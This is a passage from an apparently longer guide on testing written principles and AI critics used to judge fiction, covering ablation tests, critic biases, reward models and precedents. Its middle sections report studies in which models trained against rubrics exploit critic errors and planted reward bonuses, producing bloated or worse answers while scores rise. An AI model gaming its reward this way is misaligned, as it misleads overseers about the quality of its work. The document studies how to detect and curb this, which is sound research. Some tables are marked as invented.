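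In all five versions, the developer should show each pair in both orders, as Lee and colleagues did. The order of the principles can matter too. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) found that rearranging the criteria shifted critics' scores, and that some critics favoured the first score option on a list and others the last. Using a few random orders removed much of the error from position for most models. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) adds that a critic's verdict on one criterion can depend on which other criteria it scores at the same time.

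The wording of the principles is also worth varying. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) collects six verdicts on every pair by combining both orders of the outputs with three versions of the criteria, which differ in strictness and emphasis. If a developer instead uses paraphrases that the editors regard as equivalent, a verdict that changes with the paraphrase shows that the principles don't settle that pair for this critic.

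Critics also change their verdicts when nothing has changed, so the developer should run the real principles twice. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, show why. They turned rating scales upside down, so that 1 meant excellent instead of 5, and left the criteria alone. After converting the scores back, they calculated:

excess change = agreement between two identical runs − agreement between the normal and reversed scales

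On news summaries, Gemma 4 31B gave matching scores on the original and reversed scales 80.8 per cent of the time, and GPT-5.4 did so 81.9 per cent of the time. When the same run was repeated, Gemma reproduced its own scores 97.7 per cent of the time and GPT-5.4 only 86.2 per cent. Reversing the scale therefore lowered Gemma's agreement by 17 points and GPT-5.4's by about four. Principles can be tested against repeat runs in the same way. If swapping the real principles for irrelevant ones changes no more verdicts than a repeat run does, the real ones are having no visible effect.

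### What the results mean

The next table gives invented results for six constitutions. Each figure is the percentage of pairs on which the critic agrees with the majority of three editors.

| None | Irrelevant | Real | Reversed | Examples | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 62 | 62 | 75 | 30 | 72 | The principles tell the critic something it lacked |
| 75 | 75 | 75 | 27 | 76 | The critic already had the taste |
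| 62 | 61 | 62 | 60 | 63 | The critic makes little use of the text |
| 62 | 69 | 69 | 67 | 68 | Any long instructions help |
| 62 | 62 | 63 | 41 | 74 | The critic can pick up the standard, but the principles miss it |
| 75 | 74 | 66 | 38 | 76 | The principles override a better taste |

Reversing the principles shows whether the critic follows them, but not whether they give it any new information. A critic with good taste can follow "choose the less moving opening" by picking the opening it finds less moving. Its agreement with the editors then drops sharply, even though the principle contains no information about what makes an opening moving. To test whether the principles add information, the developer has to compare the critic's agreement with the editors when it is given the real principles, irrelevant principles and no principles.

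If the critic already had the taste, its labels may be good for training. But the constitution then doesn't explain those labels, and editing it may not change what the model learns. Outsiders who read the constitution would learn very little about what the developer is training for. It would be more honest to publish the agreement figures, the name of the critic and some sample verdicts.

If examples work much better than principles, the developer has some evidence that the critic can learn the standard but that nobody has yet put it into words. The obvious next step is to add the examples to the constitution as worked cases. But the examples might only have taught the critic that these editors like shorter openings, so it is worth checking whether they still work better than principles when both openings in a pair are the same length.

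If the principles make a good critic worse, the most likely cause is narrow principles that the critic applies too widely. Removing the principles one at a time and rerunning the test should show which ones are responsible.

Asking the critic which principle decided a case is a weaker check than any of these. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), five people rated each AI conversation in a set using the same rubric as Claude Opus 4.5, and marked which criteria had applied. The model and the people often reached similar verdicts. They agreed fairly well on which good behaviours were present (an F1 score of 0.69, where 1 is a perfect match), but much less on which faults were present (0.11). Ambiguous criteria or an awkward interface may have contributed, but similar verdicts clearly don't guarantee that the critic and the people had the same reasons.

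According to *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), when human raters disagree, comparing a critic with their pooled label often makes the critic seem to match or surpass them. The developer should therefore report agreement separately for pairs on which the editors were unanimous and pairs on which they disagreed.

### Critics and people on creative work

Critics do well on features of a story that people can check, but judging whether a story is good is harder. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) reports that a critic agreed with human annotators 89.9 per cent of the time on attributes such as genre, tone and whether the story followed the prompt, nearly as often as the annotators agreed with one another (91.6 per cent).

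In *Art or Artifice?* (Chakrabarty, Laban and colleagues, 2023), creative writing experts devised 14 yes-or-no tests for short stories. Ten other experts applied them to 48 stories and agreed moderately on individual tests, with a kappa of 0.41. Three language models were given detailed versions of the same tests, and their answers had close to zero correlation with the experts'. Those models are now obsolete, but the result shows that a particular critic can fail to apply a written standard that people apply with moderate agreement.

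In August 2026, Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi reported a result almost as poor with a newer critic, Llama 3.3 70B, in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*. The critic scored 100 stories by people and 100 by language models on 11 qualities, each with a short definition, as did 115 readers. The researchers compared the scores using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two sets of scores put everything in the same order and about 0 when the orders are unrelated. On the stories by people, tau was 0.31 for elaboration, 0.23 for overall creativity and 0.01 for surprise. Elaboration, meaning richness of detail, is the easiest of these to point to on the page. The definition of surprise mentions twists and broken expectations, but the critic still has to predict what a reader would have expected.

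The study is weaker evidence about critics in general than its title suggests. Llama 3.3 was well behind the best models by 2026. Most of the readers weren't experts, and each story had only about 2.2 ratings. If two readers' ratings correlate at a plausible 0.3, the formula for pooled ratings in Hennessey and colleagues implies that even a perfect critic would reach a tau of only about 0.5. That could explain the low figures, but it is unlikely to explain the zero for surprise. The critic also gave the human stories an average of 4.77 out of 5 for surprise, so it barely distinguished between them. Making it choose between two stories might have revealed more.

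The critic also favoured stories by AI. It gave every AI story 5 out of 5 for creativity, originality and value, while the readers saw no significant difference on those qualities between the AI stories and the others. Ansari and colleagues found a related bias in much newer models. On average, each critic ranked its own answers 1.22 places higher, out of eight, than the other critics ranked them. Without the criteria, the gap was almost the same, at 1.26. In Constitutional AI both outputs usually come from one model, so the bias should largely cancel out, but it could badly distort a test on held-out pairs that compare a magazine's stories with a model's.

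Stronger models have produced better results, though on research ideas rather than fiction. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas on six qualities without knowing which system had produced them. The experts' scores correlated with one another at 0.57 on average, and with those of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, at 0.59. The correlation for the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B was 0.43. *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026) reports that GPT-5.1 matched people's choices of the more original research proposal about 72 per cent of the time, but the test included only 60 comparisons. On some creative work, a strong critic can apparently match experts about as well as they match one another. The old failures are therefore a poor guide to how a current model will perform, and developers have more reason to test one on their own task.

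A low score doesn't prove that the critic failed to notice quality. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (November 2026), Haldar, Cho and colleagues studied Gemma 3 27B and Qwen 3.5 27B as the models scored news summaries. Just before each model gave a score, they recorded its activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. They used 1,280 summaries to fit a probe, a simple statistical model that predicts experts' ratings from the activations, and 320 to test it. The probe matched the experts better than the critic's own score did in seven of eight cases, although two of those margins were small. For coherence in Gemma, agreement with the experts was 0.50 for the model's own scores and 0.68 for the probe, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

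The biggest difference was on fluency, where Gemma's agreement with the experts rose from −0.42 to 0.56. The written rubric may have caused part of the disagreement, because it required summaries to have no formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case. The critics may have marked them down for this while the experts ignored it. If so, the critics were correctly following flawed principles.

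The probes had the advantage of learning from expert ratings, but some of the gap remained when Haldar and colleagues fitted the critic's output in the same way. Their evidence is correlational, so it doesn't show that the critic uses this information when it chooses a score. It also comes from news summaries, which differ greatly from short stories. A developer with an open model and enough judged outputs could still try a probe when the critic's verdicts aren't good enough. But the probe's labels would depend on what it learned from the judges' ratings, and changing a principle might no longer change those labels in the way its text specifies.

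## Testing the principles under optimisation

A critic can agree with the editors on held-out pairs and still be a poor guide for training. The stories in those pairs existed before anyone rewarded a model for satisfying the constitution. In ordinary fiction, a writer who notices telling details has probably also thought about pace and what to leave out, so favouring concrete detail usually selects good stories. Training can break that connection by producing stories with plenty of concrete detail but few other strengths.

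### Why an unwritten quality can get worse

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) modelled an extreme case in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. A person values several attributes of the world, but the AI system's reward covers only some of them. They assume that more of any attribute is always better, that limited resources eventually force trade-offs between attributes, and that the system keeps raising its reward indefinitely. The attributes missing from the reward then end up at their lowest possible level. Under some further conditions, the person's losses on those attributes outweigh any gains on the others.

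A toy example shows how this can look like progress at first. Let w be the effort put into qualities the constitution mentions and u the effort put into the rest, with 100 units available, and let the value of a story be √w + √u. The model starts with 20 units of each and leaves 60 unused, so the value is 8.9. Training first moves the unused units into w, which raises the value to 13.4 at w = 80. After that, w can grow only if u shrinks, and at w = 100 the value has dropped to 10. The critic's score rises throughout because it depends only on w.

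Real training doesn't meet all these assumptions. Qualities of prose often improve together, and developers usually stop early or penalise the model for moving far from where it began. The result explains why a fall is possible, but not when it will happen. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) measured such a fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised against a small model, its score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. The same curve has since appeared with written criteria.

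### A pilot before any training

A developer can look for the fall cheaply by having the critic choose among many outputs from the untrained model.

1. The model writes 65 outputs for each of 200 prompts, and the developer sets one of them aside at random.
2. Using the constitution, the critic picks the best of 1, 4, 16 and 64 of the others. A knockout tournament among 64 takes 63 comparisons, each run in both orders.
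3. Judges compare each pick with the output set aside, without knowing which is which.

The "best of 1" is a random output, so it should beat the output set aside about half the time. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the set-up. A perfect critic's pick from n outputs would win with probability n/(n + 1), because the output set aside has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the best of them all. That gives 80, 94 and 98 per cent for 4, 16 and 64 outputs. Judges make mistakes, so the observed figures would be lower. The top row of the table assumes that a majority of three judges is right 90 per cent of the time. The other rows show invented results.

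| Percentage of wins for the pick from | 1 | 4 | 16 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect critic | 50 | 74 | 85 | 89 |
| Steady rise | 50 | 60 | 68 | 74 |
| Plateau | 51 | 61 | 63 | 62 |
| Rise, then fall | 49 | 61 | 58 | 48 |

With 200 prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about seven points. If the curve seems to bend downwards, judges should also compare the pick from 64 directly with the pick from 4.

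A steady rise means that the constitution still favours better outputs among the best the model can write. That justifies a short training run, but it doesn't show that a long one would be safe. Picking the best of 64 finds outputs that the model already writes about once in 64 attempts, whereas training can produce outputs that it would almost never have written. Researchers use KL divergence to measure how far the outputs have shifted from the original model's. For the best of n, it is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 3.2 for 64, and reinforcement learning can go much further.

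A plateau suggests that the critic can reject weak outputs but can't rank good ones, as with a constitution made only of Sibley's exclusions. But the 64 outputs may also be too alike. To find out, the developer can have an editor choose the best of 16 outputs for each of a few dozen prompts and see whether other judges prefer her choices to random ones. If they don't, there was little difference in quality for the critic to detect.

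When the curve rises and then falls, the outputs the critic ranks highest share something the judges dislike. Reading the picks from 64 together often makes it obvious. If the editors can name the fault, the developer can add a principle against it and repeat the pilot on new prompts. If they can't, training on this constitution will probably make the fault more common.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test on short fiction in *Rubric Curriculum RL*. Two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, compared their own stories in pairs and picked the one with the most wins. The more stories they chose from, the more often the pick beat a single sampled story, and the larger model gained more. However, GPT-5.2 judged those comparisons, so the gains show agreement between models and are little evidence of what readers would prefer.

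### Critic error and missing criteria

A model's score can rise without its outputs improving, because the critic that scores them may misapply the criteria or the criteria may leave something out. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separate these two causes in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on medical and scientific questions that each had their own rubric. A weak critic, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs and a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. Three stronger critics (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) then marked the same answers against the same rubrics, without influencing the training. Because the answers and rubrics were the same, a gap between the training critic's marks and theirs pointed to critic error.

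Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training critic had just begun to credit and calculated:

incorrect new credits = weight of those that all three stronger critics rejected / weight of all newly credited criteria

Under the weak critic, this share rose from 39 to 65 per cent in medicine and from 63 to 75 per cent in science. By the end, most of the model's apparent new successes were ones that no stronger critic could find. Under the strong critic, the share stayed between 15 and 21 per cent in medicine and between 19 and 28 per cent in science, with no upward trend. Models two and four times larger showed the same rise when the weak critic trained them on medicine.

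In most of its errors, the critic gave full credit for half of a two-part criterion, for a claim that the answer only implied, or for raising the right topic without making the required point. The strong critic made the same kinds of mistake in similar proportions, but about a seventh as often. A critic applying "prefer grief shown through something ordinary" could easily make the third mistake by crediting an opening that mentions a kettle but doesn't use it to show grief.

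To look for missing criteria, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger critics compare the original model's medical answers with those of the model trained under the strong critic. The critics preferred the trained model on about 86 per cent of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on about 80 per cent when they did not. They scored the trained model 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness, 1.10 lower for relevance and 2.91 lower for conciseness. Its answers had grown from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

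The reversal probably happened because the rubrics gave 90.2 per cent of their weight to criteria rewarding an answer for containing something, and only 8.6 per cent to criteria about avoiding faults. It is easier to list the facts a good answer should mention than every way it might be bloated or subtly wrong. The reversal was much milder on a set of physician-written rubrics with 22.5 per cent of their weight on avoiding faults. There, the critics without a rubric preferred the original on only 57 per cent of the prompts that had a clear winner.

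The critics without a rubric were still given five qualities to judge by, including conciseness, and told to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. That instruction comes close to describing the fault in advance. No people compared the two models, and each configuration had only one training run. But *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found the same reversal in medicine over three runs with different models. Without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the original model in about two thirds of the pairs it could decide, and GPT-5.6-luna in 94 per cent.

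Mahmoud and colleagues also offer a way to detect critic error without using stronger critics. The model writes answers with the rubric in view, and the developer measures how much less likely it would have been to write them without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. Under the weak critic, the gap stopped shrinking at about the point where the stronger critics' scores peaked, while the training reward kept rising. Under the strong critic, the gap kept shrinking even though critics without a rubric preferred the original model. Developers can therefore use this measure to detect when the model has stopped learning the rubric, but they need another way to judge whether the rubric is worth learning.

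### Whether stories behave like medical answers

Medical and scientific answers make factual claims that can be wrong, so applying these results to judgements of taste is an inference. The closest evidence comes from fiction writing and is mixed.

When Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories against a fixed rubric, the reward climbed almost to its maximum, but the share of stories that GPT-5.2 preferred to the original model's levelled off early, at roughly 55 to 65 per cent. They also trained separate models, each on a single criterion such as plot coherence or character development. Over 200 steps, the stories kept improving on that criterion, but overall quality peaked around step 100 and then declined, much as in the toy example.

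*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports nearly the opposite for general writing tasks. Two critics who saw no rubric preferred the rubric-trained model to the original, one in 292 of 300 comparisons and the other in 266. The paper leaves the reason open. The original four-billion-parameter model may write so poorly that almost any sensible rubric helps. Or the critics may favour the same qualities the rubric rewards, since no editor read the results. The evidence so far suggests that a fixed rubric improves a weak model's writing and then stops helping, with less reason to expect the collapse seen in medicine.

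Which weakness a model exploits first may depend on which features good outputs already have. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a critic by adding 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had an arbitrary feature, such as certain words or self-praise. In six of eight settings the model learned to exploit the bonus, starting between step 68 and step 478. It tended to start sooner when the feature was already more common in successful answers than in unsuccessful ones. Six cases are too few to establish a pattern, but if it holds, models may be quick to exploit principles for fiction, because these mostly describe features that good stories tend to have.

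### Remedies and their limits

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, change which criteria count at each training step. They remove 30 to 50 per cent of each rubric at random and calculate the reward from the rest:

reward = Σ mⱼwⱼcⱼ / Σ mⱼwⱼ, where mⱼ is 1 if criterion j counts at this step and 0 if not

As in an ordinary rubric, w is a criterion's weight and c records whether the output meets it. The same reduced rubric applies to all outputs for a prompt, so their scores remain comparable. A trick that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on steps that omit that criterion. Yang and colleagues had a stronger critic score the models on separate benchmarks. Late in training, dropout raised these benchmark scores by up to 3 points out of 100 in medicine and 7 in science.

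Dropout works less well when rubrics repeat themselves, as they often do. If three criteria ask for the same thing and each has a 50 per cent chance of removal, all three are removed together only one time in eight. Removing similar criteria as a block brought further gains of 0.8 to 2.8 points. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the largest model's marks fell 21.5 points from their peak without dropout, and 16 to 18 points with it.

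*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* blames the way rubrics add up points. When each criterion earns its own reward, a model can miss the decision that matters and recover the points by meeting easy, less important criteria. In the paper's example, a user wrote "My baby has a fever". The trained model replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case, one of which was that the reply shouldn't bury the referral to a doctor in text.

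In these experiments, ordinary rubric training on medical questions cut the model's score for appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. The score was based on physicians' criteria held out from training. Grouping the training criteria, so that the model earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it, brought the score back to 34.9. Rewriting each group as a short description with a condition for failure brought it to 36.8. Grouping alone recovered about a third of the loss without changing the wording of the criteria, so missing criteria can't be the whole explanation. Adding one general criterion, that the answer should address the question, stay in scope and suit the person asking, raised the rewritten version's score to 43.1, but this depended on someone being able to say what was missing.

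Motwani and colleagues instead add one criterion every 100 training steps and give the newest criterion half the total weight. A frozen copy of the original model compares stories in pairs under each criterion. In automated tests, most of the benefit for fiction seemed to come from comparing stories instead of scoring them. Three professional annotators each compared 500 of the trained model's stories with the original's and preferred the trained model's 70.5 per cent of the time. This result is encouraging and, unlike most in this area, comes from human readers. But the original model wrote poorly, so a model could improve on it without the judgement needed to choose between two competent openings.

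Improving the critic reduces its errors. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) includes a prompt for writing rubrics that help a cheap critic of short stories match an expert evaluator, though the result can only be as good as that evaluator. None of these methods can supply a quality that the criteria leave out and the critic doesn't already recognise, because every subset, grouping or ordering of an incomplete list is still incomplete.

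### The case of Kimi K2

Kimi K2, a large open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2025, is the best-known case of using written criteria on subjective tasks. The technical report, *Kimi K2* (Kimi Team, 2025), describes how the model compared pairs of its own answers on tasks that included creative writing. Three core rubrics rewarded clarity and relevance, fluent and engaging conversation, and an objective, grounded tone. Two further rules banned praising the user at the start of an answer and explaining why the answer was good. Staff also wrote rubrics for particular kinds of request.

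The system worked well enough to be used in a released model, Kimi K2, which ranked first among open models and fifth overall on LMArena on 17 July 2025, based on more than 3,000 votes. But the ranking reflects everything that went into the model, and the Kimi Team give no separate result for the self-critique step. Most of the votes also came from ordinary chat, where users' choices are a poor substitute for an editor's.

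The core rubrics also contain almost nothing about what makes a story good. The Kimi Team let the critic weigh them against its own prior judgement, and kept updating the critic during training with results from tasks that have checkable answers. If Kimi K2 writes well, much of the reason may be the judgement the critic already had. Kimi K2's success is therefore stronger evidence for using AI feedback on subjective tasks than for writing down the standard.

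The Kimi Team admit that their rubrics may favour confident-sounding answers even to ambiguous questions. The rules discouraged disclaimers and hedging, and the rubrics rewarded a single clear answer, so the model may overstate its certainty. The two bans target tricks that developers can easily name. Later systems have moved towards more specific criteria. *Writer-R1* (2026), for example, generates a rubric for each writing request and has the critic mark every item against descriptions of the score bands.

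### Symptoms during training

Reward curves alone won't show most of these problems, so someone has to read the outputs during training and look for changes.

- Outputs get longer. In science, Yang and colleagues found that without dropout every late answer ran into the length limit. But a length cap may only hide the problem: in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, making answers 42 per cent shorter left their appropriateness almost unchanged.

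- Outputs become more complete and less selective. Every opening about Marta might have a meaningful object, a gesture and an unanswered question, because the constitution favours all three. Critics may call this richer, while an editor wants to cut two of them.

- Outputs grow alike. Motwani and colleagues found repeated phrases in stories from the model trained on a fixed rubric, and its word choices became more predictable. Reading twenty openings for unrelated prompts in one sitting is a good test. If half of them have a dead parent's coat on a hook, the model has found something the critic likes.

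- Easy criteria account for most of the gain. Park and Han (2026), in *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays*, broke down the marks of 30 Korean essays and found that AI essays led students' by 18.35 points out of 100. Spelling and register accounted for nearly half of that lead, while the students came first or tied for first on creativity. With only three readers, who disagreed about creativity, this says little about who writes better. But it shows why a developer should track each criterion separately.

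- Other critics stop seeing an improvement. The developer can give some outputs to a critic from another company and to the training critic without its constitution. If only the training critic with its constitution still reports progress, the model may be learning that critic's mistakes or the gaps in the text.

Judges should also compare outputs from successive saved versions of the model without knowing which version produced which. The developer should keep the version the judges prefer, even if a later one has a higher reward. The first comparison should come early. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 training steps.

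## Choosing another source of feedback

The way a constitution fails usually suggests what to try instead. If a critic agrees with the editors much more often after seeing judged pairs than after reading principles, the developer should rely more on judged pairs. If the editors can't agree, switching to another kind of training feedback won't help. The table gives a starting point for each result.

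| What the tests found | What to try | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judges still disagree after discussion | Personalise, or let a person choose | Someone has to state a preference or choose each time |
| Judges agree, but new principles no longer help | A reward model trained on their choices | Many expert judgements, and no text to inspect |
| Judged examples help the critic more than principles do | Precedents | A library of cases to maintain |
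| The critic misapplies good principles | A stronger critic, or one trained on judged pairs | Training data, and new tests after every change |
| The critic can reject weak outputs but can't rank good ones | Principles as a minimum standard, with learned preference above it | Two systems to maintain |
| Editors see little difference between the model's outputs | Fine-tuning on exemplary work | Rights to the work, and a model that imitates it |

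### Reward models trained on choices

A reward model learns directly from preference pairs, so nobody has to say why one story is better than another. *LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of stories from a Reddit forum where people write stories from shared prompts and readers vote on them. On 2,480 more recent pairs, the best reward models picked the story with more votes 78 per cent of the time. The best of ten models without this training, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did so 73 per cent of the time.

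The untrained critics had some written guidance. Fein and colleagues tried six prompts, most of which listed criteria such as imagery, tension and originality, and used the best one for each family of models. The five-point gap is therefore a rough estimate of what a model can learn from choices beyond what a short written standard provides. The estimate is rough because the reward models were also much smaller than Claude.

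Careful selection of the pairs mattered more than their number. Older stories have had more time to collect votes, so the researchers kept only pairs in which the more popular story was the newer one. The more popular story was longer in 65 per cent of these pairs, so they removed pairs until it was shorter as often as it was longer. When they trained a small reward model on 1.03 million pairs without the length correction, its accuracy levelled off at 70 per cent and it strongly favoured longer stories. With 395,000 pairs and no correction for age, accuracy levelled off at 65 per cent.

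The reward model did less well on new stories. For each of 40 prompts, Fein and colleagues generated 64 AI stories and had the reward model pick the best and the worst. Crowdworkers preferred its best story 57 per cent of the time and its worst 41 per cent, a small gap given that the best and worst of 64 stories should be fairly easy to tell apart. General readers agree so little about prose that even a perfect reward model might not have done much better. Still, the result is a good reason to run the best-of-64 pilot on a reward model as well as on a constitution.

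### Why another benchmark seems to disagree

*Beyond Correctness* (Ying, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results that seem to contradict LitBench. Its benchmark, WritingPreferenceBench, has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs of texts, in genres from poetry to advertising, all written by language models. The researchers filtered out texts with obvious errors, and trained annotators scored the rest from 0 to 3. A pair qualified if at least two of three annotators favoured the same text and the scores differed by at least one point. On average, standard reward models picked the preferred text 52.7 per cent of the time and untrained critics 53.9 per cent, both close to guessing. One reward model that reasons before it chooses, RM-R1-Qwen2.5-7B, reached 81.8 per cent in English.

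One reasoning reward model's high score is weak evidence for Ying and colleagues' suggestion that judging taste may require explicit reasoning. The other two reasoning reward models, from the same family, scored only 56.8 and 62.5 per cent in English, and one standard reward model scored 62.6. Untrained critics that reasoned did no better than those that didn't, and OpenAI's o3 scored only 48.1 per cent.

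The benchmark has other problems. Ying and colleagues describe the pairs as matched for length, but the preferred English texts averaged 1,450 words and the rejected ones 840, so a model that favours long texts would have had an advantage. In every genre but one, two of the standard reward models have identical English results, which looks like a copying error. Accuracy also varied widely between genres, but some of that variation is probably noise. For example, scores of 18.2 and 81.8 per cent on Chinese poetry are what 2 and 9 correct answers out of 11 would give.

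Most of the conflict with LitBench probably comes from the training data. Fein and colleagues trained their reward models on votes from the same forum as the test pairs. Ying and colleagues tested reward models that other developers had trained for other purposes, including one for mathematics. Those models may mostly have learned to spot errors, but the benchmark's filter had removed texts with obvious errors.

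The labels also reflect different standards. Fein and colleagues read 50 of their pairs and found that the winners on Reddit often had a twist or a clever punchline. The annotators for WritingPreferenceBench had eight hours of training and a detailed guide that ranked creative work above competent work. The untrained critics were asked only to choose by creativity, style and emotional resonance, so some of them might have done better with the full guide.

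A third benchmark, StoryRMB, supports this explanation. It was introduced in *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) and requires a model to pick the best of four stories for each of 1,133 premises. General reward models scored between 14.9 and 49.7 per cent, and several did worse than guessing. The best untrained critic, GPT-4o, scored 66.3 per cent. Xia and colleagues then trained a small reward model on about 100,000 pairs of stories, and it scored 75.0 per cent.

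| Accuracy (per cent) | LitBench | WritingPreferenceBench, English | StoryRMB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Reddit votes | Trained annotators with a guide | AI votes checked by people, or people alone |
| Guessing | 50 | 50 | 25 |
| General reward models | 57 to 70 | 47 to 82, all but one below 63 | 15 to 50 |
| Best untrained critic | 73 | 69 | 66 |
| Reward models trained on similar stories | 78 | – | 61 and 75 |

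*EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the general reward models' LitBench scores. One of them, a reasoning model from the RM-R1 family, scored 65 per cent, which is another reason to doubt that reasoning explains the 81.8 per cent.

Training a reward model on stories doesn't guarantee that it will judge them well. A Llama-based model trained on the same 100,000 pairs scored only 61.4 per cent on StoryRMB, below GPT-4o. An AI model labelled more than half of those pairs, and many of the others were labelled on the assumption that a human story is better than an AI rewrite of it, which Xia and colleagues checked on 20 samples. A reward model trained on such data may partly be learning to recognise AI prose. A developer who buys a reward model "for creative writing" should therefore test it on the editors' own held-out pairs before using it.

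### Critics that reason before choosing

A developer can also train a critic on judged pairs and have it write an explanation of each choice for people to read. The evidence on whether reasoning makes the choice more accurate is mixed. In LitBench, a model that chose directly reached 78 per cent accuracy, but adding reasoning lowered this to about 72 per cent. Fein and colleagues took the reasoning from GPT-4.1, which matched the votes only 70 per cent of the time, so the model may have been trained on poor reasoning. *RMGAP* (2026) also reports that a standard reward model did better on writing (67.7 per cent) than one that generates its judgement as text (62.4 per cent).

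Li and colleagues tried to improve the reasoning itself. They had 60,000 preference pairs, of which 12,000 came with critiques by people. From these critiques, a helper model learned to list the points that a good critique of a given pair should cover. During training, the helper marked each point in the critic's own critique as correct, missing or wrong. If the critic chose the wrong output, it received no reward. If it chose correctly, it received:

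reward = 1 + λ · 2m / (2m + u + 2e)

Here m is the number of correct points, u the number of missing points and e the number of wrong points, and λ sets how much the critique counts. A critic that chose correctly and covered three points out of five, with one missing and one wrong, would receive 1 + 0.67λ.

This raised the accuracy of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, from 67.0 to 69.6 per cent on LitBench and from 59.6 to 65.2 per cent on WQ-Arena, another writing benchmark. The best methods that used the same pairs without the critiques reached 69.3 and 61.9 per cent, so the critiques added almost nothing on LitBench but about three points on WQ-Arena. The critiques came from ordinary chatbot data. Editors' comments on stories might help more, though the study didn't test this.

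The reasoning also became more trustworthy. GPT-5.5 compared the critic's reasons with the reasons people had given, and judged them unreliable in 17.1 per cent of the cases where the critic had chosen correctly. The figure rose to 25.8 per cent when Li and colleagues removed the reward for good critiques.

Another approach is to train a model to write its own rubric for each prompt. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports 63.2 per cent for this method on WritingPreferenceBench, slightly above the 61.0 per cent for an untrained Claude Opus 4. The criteria are readable, but the best untrained critic in the original study scored higher, at 68.7 per cent.

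### Precedents

Courts decide many cases that no statute clearly covers. In Caputo's simplified picture, a judge starts with the rules, looks for patterns in precedents, and weighs the competing interests when neither settles the case. She then gives reasons, which help decide later cases. An AI critic could follow the same order, using the editors' past choices as precedents.

Chen and Zhang (2023) tested a version of this on content moderation in *Case Law Grounding*. For each new case, software retrieved the 15 most similar past cases. A person or a language model marked which of them were true precedents, and those precedents determined the decision. The tasks were to decide whether three Reddit communities would keep or remove a comment, and how toxic two groups of people would find a post. For comparison, other participants and models worked from written guidelines.

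Precedents did better than guidelines in four of the five groups, by 16 to 23 percentage points when people made the decisions and by 21 to 33 when language models did. The exception was a community with permissive moderators, where the difference wasn't statistically significant. The gains seemed to depend on making the precedents binding. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, people who read the same cases but could decide as they liked did no better than people with guidelines. Chen and Zhang didn't test non-binding precedents with language models because the cases wouldn't all fit in a prompt, a limit that current models don't have.

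These results may not carry over to taste. Two comments that advertise a chat server are alike in the way that matters to a moderator. For the openings about Marta, the same software would probably retrieve other stories about dead parents, but the most useful precedent might be a story about a bus journey that the editors preferred for what it left unsaid. Storing the editors' reasoning with each case, as Zou and Xu recorded it, would give the software something better to search.

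Precedents can also mislead a critic. *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026) reports that the facts of past cases and their recorded outcomes influence models differently, and that the size of each effect depends on the model. A developer can check whether a critic is copying outcomes by reversing the recorded outcomes of a few loosely related precedents. If the critic's verdicts reverse too, it is probably following the outcomes regardless of whether the cases are comparable.

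### Fine-tuning on exemplary work

If the model never writes anything the editors would choose, better feedback can't help much, but the developer can fine-tune the model on work the editors admire. The best evidence comes from Chakrabarty and colleagues' study comparing AI models with 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes.

The writers and the models each had to write a passage of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 celebrated authors. In the prompted condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the writers: 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style written by literature students, and details of what the passage should contain. In the fine-tuned condition, the researchers trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. They cut the books into short passages,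 had GPT-4o describe the content of each one, and trained each copy to write the passages from their descriptions.

The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which. The researchers report odds ratios, where 1 means no preference and higher numbers favour AI. Each ratio divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the odds of choosing the AI passage. The table therefore also gives the approximate percentage of AI choices each ratio implies.

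| | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, writing quality | 0.13 (27%) | 1.87 (58%) |
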